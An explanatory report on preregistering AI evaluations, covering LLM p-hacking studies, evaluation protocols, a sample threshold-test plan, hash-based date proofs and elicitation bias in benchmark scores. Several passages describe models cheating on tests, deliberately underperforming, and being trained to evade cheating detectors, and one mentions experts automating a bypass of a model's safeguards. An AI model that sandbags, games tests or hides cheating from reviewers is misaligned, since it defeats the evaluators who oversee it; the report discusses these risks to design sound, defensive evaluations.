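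Even a light system depends on researchers understanding its purpose. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their preregistration forms while building a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students had to be prompted to commit to specific choices, such as how to fill in missing answers. When asked what they would do if the model scored worse than expected on the test data, three said they would adjust it and test it again on the same data. That would make the final score unreliable unless they reported every attempt. Two students thought they should be able to keep updating their registration. Still, five of the six saw benefits in the process. The study was tiny, and the students had 90 minutes to learn and use the method, so it can't show how experienced evaluators would behave. But it suggests that posting a form won't change much if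 staff see it as paperwork.

### Registering before the next model exists

Researchers can't tune an analysis to a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes and tests a method based on this fact. The method is for studies that use a large language model (LLM) to label data, where a researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. Researchers finalize the procedure using existing models, register it with a list of the kinds of future model that qualify, and then use the first qualifying model released.

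Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks in which they knew there was no real effect. In the first, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The researchers assumed that people had written them all, since they predate widely available chatbots. In the second, models judged which day was lower in calories in each of 100 pairs of daily food diaries. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. The team tried 11 configurations, which varied the prompt, the randomness of the output and whether models saw items singly or in batches. It counted a configuration as a successful "hack" if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

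The team first ran the configurations on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It registered its plan on 25 March 2026 and then tested six models released later. The confirmatory result came from the first of these, xAI's Grok 4.20. Seven hacks had worked on OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the last model released before registration, but six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 hacks in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task failed on the next model, or about 73% in each. Most of these comparisons involve models that were already available when the team registered, so they are much weaker evidence of what registration achieves. But a researcher who tried to game the method by picking the most promising configuration would still have failed at least 60% of the time. When the team resampled the diaries to create real differences, testing the next model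 confirmed them about as well as retesting the same model. The median wait for a new model was only 10.3 days.

The protection came from having to choose a configuration beforehand, and waiting for a newer model would not have been enough by itself. On four of the six later models, at least one of the 11 configurations still produced a hack, so a researcher who was free to try them all would often have found one.

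Seven confirmatory cases are very few, and all of them came from GPT 5.4, which was missing from the registered plan's list of existing models. This omission probably did not matter. The team's published results include five hacks on GPT 5.3 Chat, the most recent model on the list, and none of them worked on Grok 4.20.

The low bar for a hack is a bigger problem. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts, so many of the hacks in the diary task may have been luck. Only 2 of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the rate that Thomas and colleagues say a one-sided test would need for significance. In that task, 24% of all usable results crossed the 53% threshold, and a configuration that had crossed it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time. Finding a hack on one model therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage on the next. That supports the proposal,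 but it also means there may have been few real hacks to stop. In the review task, hacks carried over 26% of the time, although only about 12% of all usable results were hacks, so some prompting tricks seem to work on more than one model.

Evaluators can't adopt the whole method, because they have to report on a particular model and can't substitute the next one. They can still follow the same sequence, using existing models to settle their rules and registering those rules before a new model arrives. Thomas and colleagues tested only yes-or-no labelling tasks, so nobody yet knows how much this would improve estimates of a model's abilities.

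### A plan that exposed a failure

Zhu and Zhang used a registered plan to test a measuring instrument, and the instrument failed. It was a language model acting as an observer, and they wanted to know whether it could judge from part of a worked solution whether the final answer would be right. Before studying that question, they had to show that the observer's readings were consistent, so they set pass marks in advance.

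In the first round, the observer assessed four solutions to each of a set of arithmetic problems, then reassessed some of them in the same session. The plan required a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rankings, but the result was 0.40. Zhu and Zhang then redesigned the observer to rank ten solutions at a time. They sent it 100 requests and repeated them unchanged at least 24 hours later. At least 99% of the rankings had to match, but only 78% did. Every request in both tests went through without a technical fault, so checking only the software would have found nothing wrong.

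Without the plan, Zhu and Zhang could easily have reported a success. In the same 100 repeats, the observer chose the same top solution 95 times and put pairs of solutions in the same order 98.6% of the time. A researcher who picked either measure afterwards could have called the observer nearly stable and defended the choice by saying that most users only care about the top answer. Because they had committed to exact matches, Zhu and Zhang reported a failure and never reached their original question.

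The plan made the failure visible, but it wasn't a good one. They had set both pass marks without a pilot study to find out what was achievable. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so the observer had nothing meaningful to rank. When they later tested models from four providers, the typical rate of exact agreement on the same day ranged from 74% to 88%, and none came close to 99%. The follow-up that showed the second pass mark was out of reach cost about three yuan, or less than half a US dollar.

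Zhu and Zhang now recommend measuring an instrument's normal variation in a pilot and simulating how often good and bad instruments would pass before fixing the threshold. They also advise matching the measure to the claim, so that a study that uses only the top answer does not require full rankings to be identical. Evaluators who register a pass mark for an untried task suite could make the same mistake. To avoid it, they can pilot the suite on older models without seeing any results from the new one.

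### Which evaluations to register

Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only for confirmatory research in areas where a false result could do serious harm, such as software that supports medical or legal decisions. Carro and colleagues consider it most valuable when people will use the results as evidence in audits, external reviews or high-stakes decisions. They advise against using their protocol for work on very short timelines, purely exploratory analysis, and routine evaluations with settled methods. They also consider the protocol a poor fit for studies of how much AI improves people's performance at a task, since these can follow established practice in psychology and the social sciences.

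These recommendations suggest sorting evaluations by how people will use the results. A report may contain several kinds of result, so evaluators should sort each claim separately.

**Threshold tests that support a decision** need a full registered plan. An example is a test of whether a model is capable enough to require stronger safeguards before release. The threshold serves the same purpose as a trial's primary outcome, and a late change to the scoring could reverse the decision. Carro and colleagues consider such tests among the most suitable for their protocol, but they consider urgent tests unsuitable, and many threshold tests are urgent. Evaluators can resolve this conflict by registering a standing plan before they get access to a new model, then adding a short dated note about anything specific to that model. The plan should not stop staff from investigating a worrying result. If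 unplanned work reveals a dangerous ability, evaluators should clearly label the finding as exploratory, and decision-makers should take it into account.

**Routine repeated benchmarks** can use one public, versioned protocol for many models, and a fresh registration for each model would add little. Hofman and colleagues expect standardised benchmarks to leave researchers less freedom. But a benchmark is only routine while its rules still give a usable result, and METR's rules did not for GPT-5.6 Sol. When evaluators make a major new judgment, they should report it as a deviation from the protocol. If a company or government will use the score to make a decision, the evaluator should treat the benchmark as a threshold test.

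**Open-ended red teaming.** Red teamers try to make a model misbehave and need to change their approach as they learn, so they should not register a list of attacks. If they find a way past a model's safeguards and others can repeat it, the finding is valid however they found it. But a claim about how often attacks succeed depends on which attacks the team counts, and a claim that the team found nothing means little unless readers know how hard it looked. For either claim, the team should register how much time and access it will have and how it will count successes.

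Evaluators should publish first looks at new behaviour promptly as exploratory results, without a registered plan. If the behaviour seems important, they can then write down exactly what they expect to see and test it on fresh tasks, as van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest for language research. They could also register the prediction and wait for the next model. But if the behaviour doesn't appear in that model, the first observation may still have been correct, because the developer may have trained the behaviour away. Evaluators also need to run the new tasks on the original model to find out whether the first result was a fluke.

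## Writing the plan and proving when it was written

A useful plan is specific enough for staff to follow under pressure, and someone other than the evaluator can confirm when it was written. Evaluators can take much of the wording from existing templates. Proving the date is harder because evaluators usually want to keep their tests secret.

### How the AI Security Institute plans a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) finishes designing an evaluation before it starts setting up the model, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). Staff write up the planned experiments and a draft report of the results, revise both after review, and wait for approval before going further.

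AISI calls this preregistration. The plan explains how the model might cause harm and describes the tasks, the elicitation guidelines, the scoring protocol, the analysis, and the human or AI scores that staff will use for comparison. It also covers the form of the results, including the headline statements that staff expect to make.

Drafting a report before there are any results is an easy way to find gaps in the plan. A team that tries to write "the model completed __% of the tasks" has to decide whether a run that crashed halfway counts as an attempt. The draft could also bias the analysis, because staff who have written down the headline they expect may look harder for errors when the result contradicts it. They can reduce this risk by drafting one headline for a high score and another for a low one.

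AISI leaves the final prompts, tool setup and model settings out of the plan because staff can only tune these once they have the model. This gives staff some room to choose them after seeing results, which they limit by tuning on one set of tasks and testing on another.

AISI says it plans this way so that staff know what the report will look like, have less to do during testing, and leave time for research directors and outside advisers to check the work. It does not mention preventing staff from choosing a flattering analysis, though an approved scoring protocol should help with that too. The process is internal, so readers have to trust that the plan existed and that staff followed it.

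In 2024, AISI wanted to define in advance which results would put a model above each capability threshold, but it had not yet done so. It was also piloting a tiered system, in which "concerning or surprising" results from quick automated tests would lead to slower, more thorough tests. Unless staff define "surprising" beforehand, they have to decide whether to keep testing after seeing the scores.

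AISI's approach has since entered international guidance. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guide for evaluators in July 2026. The guide, *Best Practice*, defines preregistration in almost the same words that AISI used in 2024 and calls it best practice. AISI's partners evidently endorse the method, but a glossary definition doesn't show how often any of them uses it.

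### PREP-Eval's six phases

PREP-Eval, the protocol from Carro and colleagues, covers a whole evaluation from first idea to final report. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** Evaluators state why they are testing, what they will measure and how precise the answer must be. They also list their resources and the things that could go wrong.
2. **Evaluation design.** They compare the available methods, justify their choice and specify the analysis.
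3. **Project plan.** They write a timeline, circulate the plan for comment and, at step 3.2, register it.
4. **Data collection.** They run pilots, then the full experiment, and clean the data.
5. **Data analysis.** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and test its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions and review.** They interpret the results and review the process. At step 6.4 they file a final report that explains every deviation from the plan.

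In the first phase, evaluators state the purpose of a project separately from its technical objective, because they often confuse the two. The purpose might be to learn whether a model could help a novice break into a company's network, while the objective is to measure the model's success rate on 40 hacking puzzles. When a plan states both, readers can judge how well meeting the objective would serve the purpose.

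Pilots come at step 4.1, after registration, so a team that followed the steps in order could repeat Zhu and Zhang's mistake of registering an unreachable pass mark. Any pilots on older models should come before step 3.2.

The second problem is more serious. At step 5.1, evaluators look through the data for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan, then carry out the "planned" analysis at step 5.2. This reintroduces the forking-paths problem into a registered study. Carro and colleagues rely on the account of deviations at step 6.4 to expose any changes. It would be safer to run the registered analysis first, save the result, and explore afterwards.

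Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, of which five are reconstructions of existing studies and one is hypothetical. The cases show evaluators how to fill in the forms, but not whether using PREP-Eval changes what evaluators find or report.

### The details worth fixing

Vaccaro offers a more detailed template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, and shows why the details matter with an experiment in the same paper on anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Vaccaro tested nine language models under every combination of three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. That made 2,430 versions of the experiment, any of which a researcher could have defended and published alone. In some versions the models showed stronger anchoring than people typically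 do, in others they showed none, and in some their estimates moved away from the anchor.

The template therefore has fields for:

- **The model.** Researchers give the exact version, the date of access, the randomness settings, and the limits on tokens, time and retries.
- **The prompts.** They copy these word for word, including system messages and worked examples.
- **Exclusions.** They say what they will do with refusals and garbled answers. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 40 of the rest right, its score is 40% with refusals counted as wrong and 50% with refusals left out.
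- **The grader.** If another AI model marks the answers, they give its version and prompt, and say how they will handle disagreements between graders.
- **Pilot history.** They disclose how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis.
- **Staged decisions.** They write rules for later choices. In Vaccaro's example, pilot accuracy below 20% means adding 500 tokens of context, and accuracy above 90% means switching to harder questions from a backup set.

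Researchers who plan to test several models or prompts must list them all and report every result. They also sign a statement that data collection has not begun.

Vaccaro's rule on prompts conflicts with AISI's practice because the two have different aims. In a behavioural experiment, the wording of the prompt is part of what the researcher is testing, so changing it changes the experiment. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to adapt the prompt to that model. Evaluators can still commit to a prompt before the model attempts the main suite. They first register how they will tune it, including for how long and on which practice tasks, and then time-stamp the final version.

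### What official and expert guidance asks for

Several bodies now recommend planning ahead, but they give less practical detail than PREP-Eval or Vaccaro's template. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers suggestions for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI) at each stage from design to documentation. It is written partly for companies that must evaluate their models under the EU's AI Act. Carro and colleagues report that it recommends preregistration at the design stage as a gold standard, but that it and similar guidance give few details on how to do it.

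In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, its voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide first covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, then running the tests, and then analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, but NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the international network's July guide still cites the draft. In November, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked for comments on a separate draft about measuring how much AI improves human performance.

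The International Network asks evaluators to decide, before they develop or run a test, why they are testing and exactly what ability they want to measure. It also asks them to write down what they expect each benchmark to measure and, where possible, to calculate how many test items they need. They should label the record of each run as debugging, development or final, which makes it harder to present a lucky trial run as the final test.

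The Network's most concrete advice is to divide the test items into three sets. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on perhaps two to five items. They tune prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the items and keep the remaining 20 to 30% unseen for the final score. The Network calls failure to separate tuning data from final data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

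These proportions are a rule of thumb and would work poorly for some agent tests. In a suite of about 230 tasks, like METR's, the final set would contain only 46 to 69 tasks, few of them long. A small development set, such as METR's, leaves more tasks for the score but gives staff less to tune on. The Network's guide does not cover agent tests, though the Network says that many of the guide's practices apply to them.

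When evaluators find a fault during testing, the Network tells them to record it and consider whether to rerun the affected part, but leaves the decision to them. By then they may know whether a rerun is likely to raise the score. A plan can settle much of this decision in advance.

### A sample plan for an agent test

The plan below is for a hypothetical threshold test, and its numbers are illustrative. An evaluator will have ten days with an unreleased model, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards if the model can do a long day's software work unaided.

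**Question.** Does the model succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 4 to 16 hours?

**Model and tasks.** We will test the exact model version the developer names on day one. It will attempt 60 private tasks (suite version 3.1), with four runs per task and 8 million tokens per run.

**Earlier work.** We have run this suite on two older models. None of our staff has used any version of the new one.

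**Test setup.** We will spend at most two days tuning the setup on 12 practice tasks that are not in the suite. We may try up to ten setups and will use the one with the highest average score. We will time-stamp that setup before the main runs begin.

**Headline number.** We will report the average success rate across tasks, counting every run in which the model cheated as a failure. We will calculate a 95% interval by resampling tasks. We will also give, beside the headline number, the rate with successful cheating counted as success.

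**Conclusion.** We will conclude "below the threshold" if the whole interval is under 50% and "above the threshold" if the whole interval is at or above 50%. Otherwise we will report "undetermined" and advise the developer to apply the stronger safeguards.

**Stopping rule.** Testing ends when every task has four finished runs, or at noon on day eight if that comes first. We will start the runs in random order, and nobody will calculate the overall score before testing ends.

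Our methods lead, who will not see the scores, will decide how to handle any case this plan does not cover and will record the reasons before anyone changes a mark. An outside adviser will read the record and may publish a dissent in our report.

| If we see this | We will do this |
|---|---|
| The model may have taken the answer from the test files, altered the test or broken a written rule | Two reviewers who do not know the overall score judge the run separately, and a third settles any disagreement |
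| Nobody could complete a task as written | Drop the task for the headline, and report the score with and without it |
| More than six tasks are broken | Publish no headline number |
| A run crashes for reasons unrelated to the model | Restart it, at most twice, and keep every log |
| More than 10% of runs reach the token limit | Let those runs continue to 16 million tokens, once, use the new score as the headline, and report both |
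| Some tasks lack four finished runs at the deadline | Use the finished runs if every task has at least two, and otherwise publish no headline number |
| The model deliberately fails in three or more runs | Do not conclude "below" |
| Counting cheating as success, keeping a broken task or reversing an unforeseen decision would change the conclusion | Report "undetermined" and show both results |

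Before testing, an evaluator can check whether such a plan could answer its question. The interval is widest when the model always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. With 60 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is then √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 13 points each way. A score between roughly 38% and 62% might therefore leave the question unanswered. If the developer needs a more precise answer, the evaluator has to find more tasks, because extra runs on the same 60 would not narrow the interval in that case.

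The last row of the table gives the conditions that would change the conclusion. Suppose the model finishes all 240 runs, passes 84 honestly and passes another 45 by cheating. The headline success rate is 35%, and even the widest interval, from 23 to 47%, is below the 50% threshold. If cheating counts as success, the rate is about 54% and the interval includes the threshold. The evaluator would then have to report "undetermined", even if it was confident in the headline rate.

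Some of the rules still require judgment. Reviewers can disagree about whether a model altered a test or fixed a genuine bug in it, and they may struggle to tell deliberate failure from incompetence. The plan therefore names who decides and limits what they know, as clinical trials do. A small organisation may not easily find a methods lead who can avoid the scores for eight days, in which case it could ask the outside adviser to decide.

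### Proving the date

To prove when it wrote a plan, an evaluator needs a date recorded by someone else. Anyone can change the date on a file, and posting the plan on the evaluator's own website is only slightly better, because the evaluator can edit the page later. It can get an outside date in four ways.

**A public archive** is the simplest option. The evaluator uploads the plan to a site such as the Open Science Framework, where anyone can read it straight away. Carro and colleagues argue that this also discourages researchers from registering a study they have already finished, because a team that has secretly collected its data can't easily comply if a reader or an oversight body asks for even a small change. A public archive suits standing rules on scoring and analysis, which don't have to reveal any tasks.

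**An embargoed deposit** goes into the same kind of archive, but its contents stay hidden until the evaluator releases them. The evaluator could keep an embarrassing plan hidden permanently, so when making the deposit, it should announce that the deposit exists and which evaluation it covers.

**A trusted third party**, such as a university or another evaluator, can hold the plan and confirm when it arrived. It can also read the plan and compare it with the report before publication, a role closer to that of a Registered Report's editor. But every extra reader is a security risk. AISI restricts sensitive material to staff who need it and uses code names for companies and individual tests, so it would probably share a full plan with very few outsiders.

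**A published hash** lets an evaluator prove when a plan was written without showing the plan to anyone. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find a second file that matches it. *Hashmarks*, a proposal for benchmarks that protect sensitive information, gives the example of a website that checks passwords by comparing hashes, so it doesn't need to store the passwords.

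To register a plan this way, the evaluator computes

h = SHA-256(plan + r)

where r is a long random string added to the end of the plan. It publishes h somewhere with a trustworthy date. After the test, it releases the plan and r, and any reader can recompute h and see whether it matches. The random string prevents guessing. If an outsider knew everything in the plan except a pass mark in whole percentages, they could otherwise hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

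Readers can check a plan's hash only if the evaluator releases the whole plan, which is a problem if some tasks must stay secret for years. The evaluator can instead hash the task files separately, again with a random string, and include that hash in the plan. It can then publish the full plan without revealing the tasks. If someone later suspects that the tasks changed after the results came in, an auditor with access can hash them again and compare the result with the published hash.

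PRML, a small open-source project, automates this for AI tests. Before a run, the evaluator fills in nine fields in a standard text file. The software hashes the file with SHA-256 and gets a time stamp from an independent authority. It can also add the hash to a public log. Anyone can later check the record on their own computer, and the checker returns "pass", "fail" or "tampered". The developer claims only that PRML proves the pass mark was set before the run, not that the result is correct. PRML has no standard way to link the registered file to evidence from the run, and almost nobody has adopted it.

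### What a hash cannot prove

A dated hash shows that a plan existed by a certain date, but the evaluator could still have written the plan to fit earlier trial runs. For an unreleased model, the developer can rule this out by confirming that it first gave the evaluator access after that date. For a model that is already public, readers have to rely on the evaluator's account of any trial runs.

A hash also cannot prove that there was only one plan. Suppose an evaluator is unsure whether to count cheating as failure, whether to include public tasks and whether to raise the token limit. These three yes-or-no choices make eight possible plans. The evaluator could publish a hash of each plan in an obscure place and later reveal only the plan that gives the result it prefers. Embargoed deposits have the same weakness. An evaluator can address this concern by registering all its plans in one announced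 place, numbering them and promising to open every one. Readers would then notice a missing number, although they would still have to trust that the evaluator had not registered other plans elsewhere. A third party that agrees to hold only one plan per evaluation offers a similar safeguard.

A hash also can't show whether the plan was sensible or whether staff followed it. To judge that, someone has to read the plan alongside the report, as Goldacre's team did for clinical trials. Evaluators could make this easier by numbering the rules in the plan and using the same numbers in the report.

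### What a developer could gain from seeing the plan

A developer that sees the tasks in advance could train its model on them. Keeping the tasks secret guards against this, but Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that private benchmarks are harder to trust. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data withheld from them beforehand, starting with models that handle both images and text.

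A developer might also exploit a plan that contains no tasks. If it knows that a score of 50% will trigger costly safeguards, it could submit an earlier version of the model that is likely to score 45%, or train the model to do worse on that kind of work. If it knows how reviewers search for cheating, it could train the model to cheat in ways they won't notice. None of this has to be deliberate. For example, a team that trains against a known detector may end up with a model that still cheats but evades the detector.

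Other parts of a plan are safe to share, such as a rule that cheating counts as failure. A developer that knows this rule can benefit only by making its model cheat less, which the evaluator wants, or hide its cheating better, which the evaluator can guard against by keeping its detection methods private. Before sharing any rule, an evaluator can ask whether it would mind if the developer did everything possible to score well under it.

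Sharing the scoring rules with the developer before testing has advantages too. Its engineers may notice that the agent software sends instructions in a format the model handles badly, which would make the model look weaker than it is. The developer can also object to a rule before either side knows what result it will produce. If it objects only after a bad score, readers may suspect that the score prompted the objection. AISI wants regular technical discussions with developers before and during testing, but says evaluators and companies still have to work out how much to share without revealing the full method.

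Keeping the plan secret protects the tasks only until testing begins. The developer usually runs an unreleased model on its own servers, so it can record every prompt the evaluator sends unless it has agreed not to. AISI therefore considers guarantees against logging important for protecting its tests. For an evaluator that reuses the same tasks on several models, such a guarantee matters more than an embargo on the plan. But if the developer keeps no logs, it cannot later confirm when testing began. The evaluator can ask the developer to record the time of first access and nothing about the prompts.

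## Choosing the test setup and deciding when to stop

An evaluator can write its scoring rules months before a model arrives, but much of elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, has to wait until the evaluator has the model. AISI lists five methods: rewording the prompt, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on similar tasks, bypassing its safeguards, and building software around it that adds tools and queries it repeatedly. Staff can't know beforehand which of these will help a new model, so AISI leaves final prompts out of its registered plans.

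Adapting the test setup to a model can raise its score substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when its agent software used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a conversation as it gets longer. It also cites an AISI test on simulated networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. An evaluator that had not adapted its setup would have underestimated the models in both cases. But staff usually adapt a setup after seeing how the model scores with it, so the final score partly reflects how long they kept trying.

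### Strongest performance or fair comparison

How much effort an evaluator should put into getting the best performance from a model depends on the question. If a government wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, the evaluator should look for the best setup it can find, because attackers will do the same. If readers want to know whether a model is better than its predecessor, the evaluator should put equal effort into both models. An extra week of tuning the new model would improve the answer to the government's question, but it would bias the comparison unless the old model got an extra week too.

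"Equal effort" can mean the same setup, number of tokens, spending or staff days, and the model that looks best may depend on which of these is held equal. For comparisons, OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, then using either one shared setup or a small group of standard setups chosen beforehand. It cites METR as an example. METR uses the same few agent programs for all the estimates it reports together, and it retested models when it changed its task suite and testing software.

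More elicitation doesn't always make an evaluation more accurate, even when the question is about the worst case. AISI's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied it automatically across many harmful requests. That was a fair test of whether the safeguards could withstand experts, but it would exaggerate the danger from a novice with only a few hours to spend. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to match the setup and budget to the attacker they have in mind.

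### The best of ten setups

Suppose a model succeeds on half of all tasks of some kind, and an evaluator tests it on 100 of them. The standard error of the measured success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. If the evaluator tries ten setups that are all equally good, their scores will scatter around 50% by chance, and staff will naturally pick the highest.

The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of ten setups will therefore overstate the model's true rate by about 1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points on average, and the evaluator will typically report about 58% for a model whose true rate is 50%. The expected error is 2.8 points with two setups and 12.5 points with a hundred.

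The error is smaller if every setup faces the same 100 tasks, because an easy sample of tasks raises all ten scores together and gives no setup an advantage. If the errors of any two setups have correlation ρ, the winner looks too good by

1.54 × 5 × √(1 − ρ)

points on average. This is 5.4 points when ρ is 0.5 and 3.4 when it is 0.8. Luck also matters less when one setup really is much better than the rest, since it will usually win on merit.

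Even a few points can move a model across a threshold or give a false appearance of progress. If staff try ten setups on a new model and one on its predecessor, then report each model's best score, the new model will tend to score higher even if the two are equally capable.

### Practice tasks and test tasks

Evaluators can remove the bias from picking the best-scoring setup by tuning on development tasks and scoring on separate test tasks, as AISI does. The chosen setup's luck on the development tasks doesn't carry over to the test tasks, so in the example above its expected test score is the correct 50%. The remedy fails if staff dislike the test score, adjust the prompt and test again on the same tasks.

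Splitting the tasks also leaves fewer for each purpose. If an evaluator with 100 tasks keeps 25 for the final score, that score's standard error doubles to 10 points. If it keeps most of them for the final score, it may choose the setup badly. With 12 development tasks and one run on each, the standard error is about 14 points. A setup that is truly 10 points better than another would then score lower roughly three times in ten, assuming independent errors. Running each development task several times would help, as would dropping the weakest setups early and using the remaining runs on the others.

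The development tasks need to resemble the test tasks, too. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, publishes some tasks for practice but reports the leading scores only on hidden ones (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A prize-winning entrant in its 2026 contest warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score (ARC Prize, 2026). A mismatch like this can lead staff to choose a setup that understates the model's ability, though it doesn't inflate the final score.

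ARC Prize's testing policy is meant to stop developers from tuning on the hidden tasks through repeated testing. ARC Prize tells developers that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they should not expect rounds of feedback. It also bars them from keeping the data, though it acknowledges that tasks sent to outside companies may leak over time.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

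Even with a single setup, an evaluator can bias the result by using the score to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a model succeeds exactly half the time, and 50% is the threshold for stronger safeguards. The model has about an even chance of reaching the threshold after one batch of 100 runs on new tasks. If the evaluator adds a second batch only when the first falls short, and then pools the two, the chance rises to 62.5%.

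If the evaluator keeps going for up to n batches and stops as soon as the pooled score crosses the line, the chance of crossing is

1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. (This ignores exact ties.) For five batches the chance is about 75%, and for ten it is about 82%. Nothing about the model has changed, and each batch may have been run perfectly.

The bias can also make a model look safer than it is. In the tiered system that AISI was piloting in 2024, a dangerous model that scored low on the quick automated tests might never reach the deeper ones. AISI acknowledged that the quick tests had low accuracy and might not draw out a model's full ability, and it listed as an open question how far they could replace the deeper tests. An evaluator could investigate this by also running the deeper tests on some models that score low on the quick ones.

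Raising the token limit is different from adding runs, because extra tokens may let a model do things it otherwise couldn't. In AISI's test on simulated networks, performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. No single score from such a test is the model's limit, so an evaluator should report scores at several token budgets. OpenAI recommends describing a score that is still rising as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost per success, since an attacker may not care that a model fails nine times in ten if ten attempts are cheap.

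The number of attempts matters in the same way. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, it let the model produce either 6 or 1,024 samples per task. OpenAI chose these settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples and 87.5% with 1,024, which used 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Because ARC Prize reported both scores, readers could see how much the extra computing improved the result.

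### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC Prize's latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one setup and 70.3% in another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores, a similar pair for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and only the standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score in the table comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model. That score is presumably from the adapter, since Fable's standard score is much lower.

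| Model | Provider adapter | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's model leads in the first column and Anthropic's in the second. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models.

When ARC Prize tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September, it explained the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal software and must choose for themselves which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter shows how well a model does with its developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra are compaction and carrying over the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

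The 70.3% score is the right one for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with its rivals under the same conditions. It is also the relevant score for ARC Prize's ambition, because ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. The 100% score is a better guide to what the model can do in software designed for it.

A common setup isn't necessarily neutral, though. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the low score to software that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation, whereas OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons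 fair. Both arguments are reasonable. Identical software treats models equally in one sense, but it puts a model at a disadvantage if that model was trained to rely on something the software lacks.

ARC Prize introduced the second setup after a developer complained about a low score, but it kept the standard setup, labelled both results and promised to report both in future. Replacing the standard setup would have been worrying. Both setups had been public for more than two months when GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November, so nobody could have chosen them to suit its scores.

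ARC Prize also published all twelve of its results for GPT-6 Astra, covering six levels of reasoning effort in each of the two setups. The adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, with the best at the third-highest level. Choosing the highest of the six may have raised the model's adapter score by a point or two, far less than the 37-point gap between the best scores in the two setups. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap either.

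Other people can easily leave out the labels when they repeat a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without naming the setup in that sentence. Anyone who compares this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is comparing different setups as well as different models. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an impressive improvement.

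### Published rules on budgets and advice

ARC Prize has unusually clear rules on how much testing it will do. It uses a single run for each result, which prevents it from repeating a test until it gets a score it likes but also hides how much the scores vary. Models get no extra tools unless the published configuration lists them. If ARC Prize leaves out a level of reasoning effort, it promises to say so and explain why.

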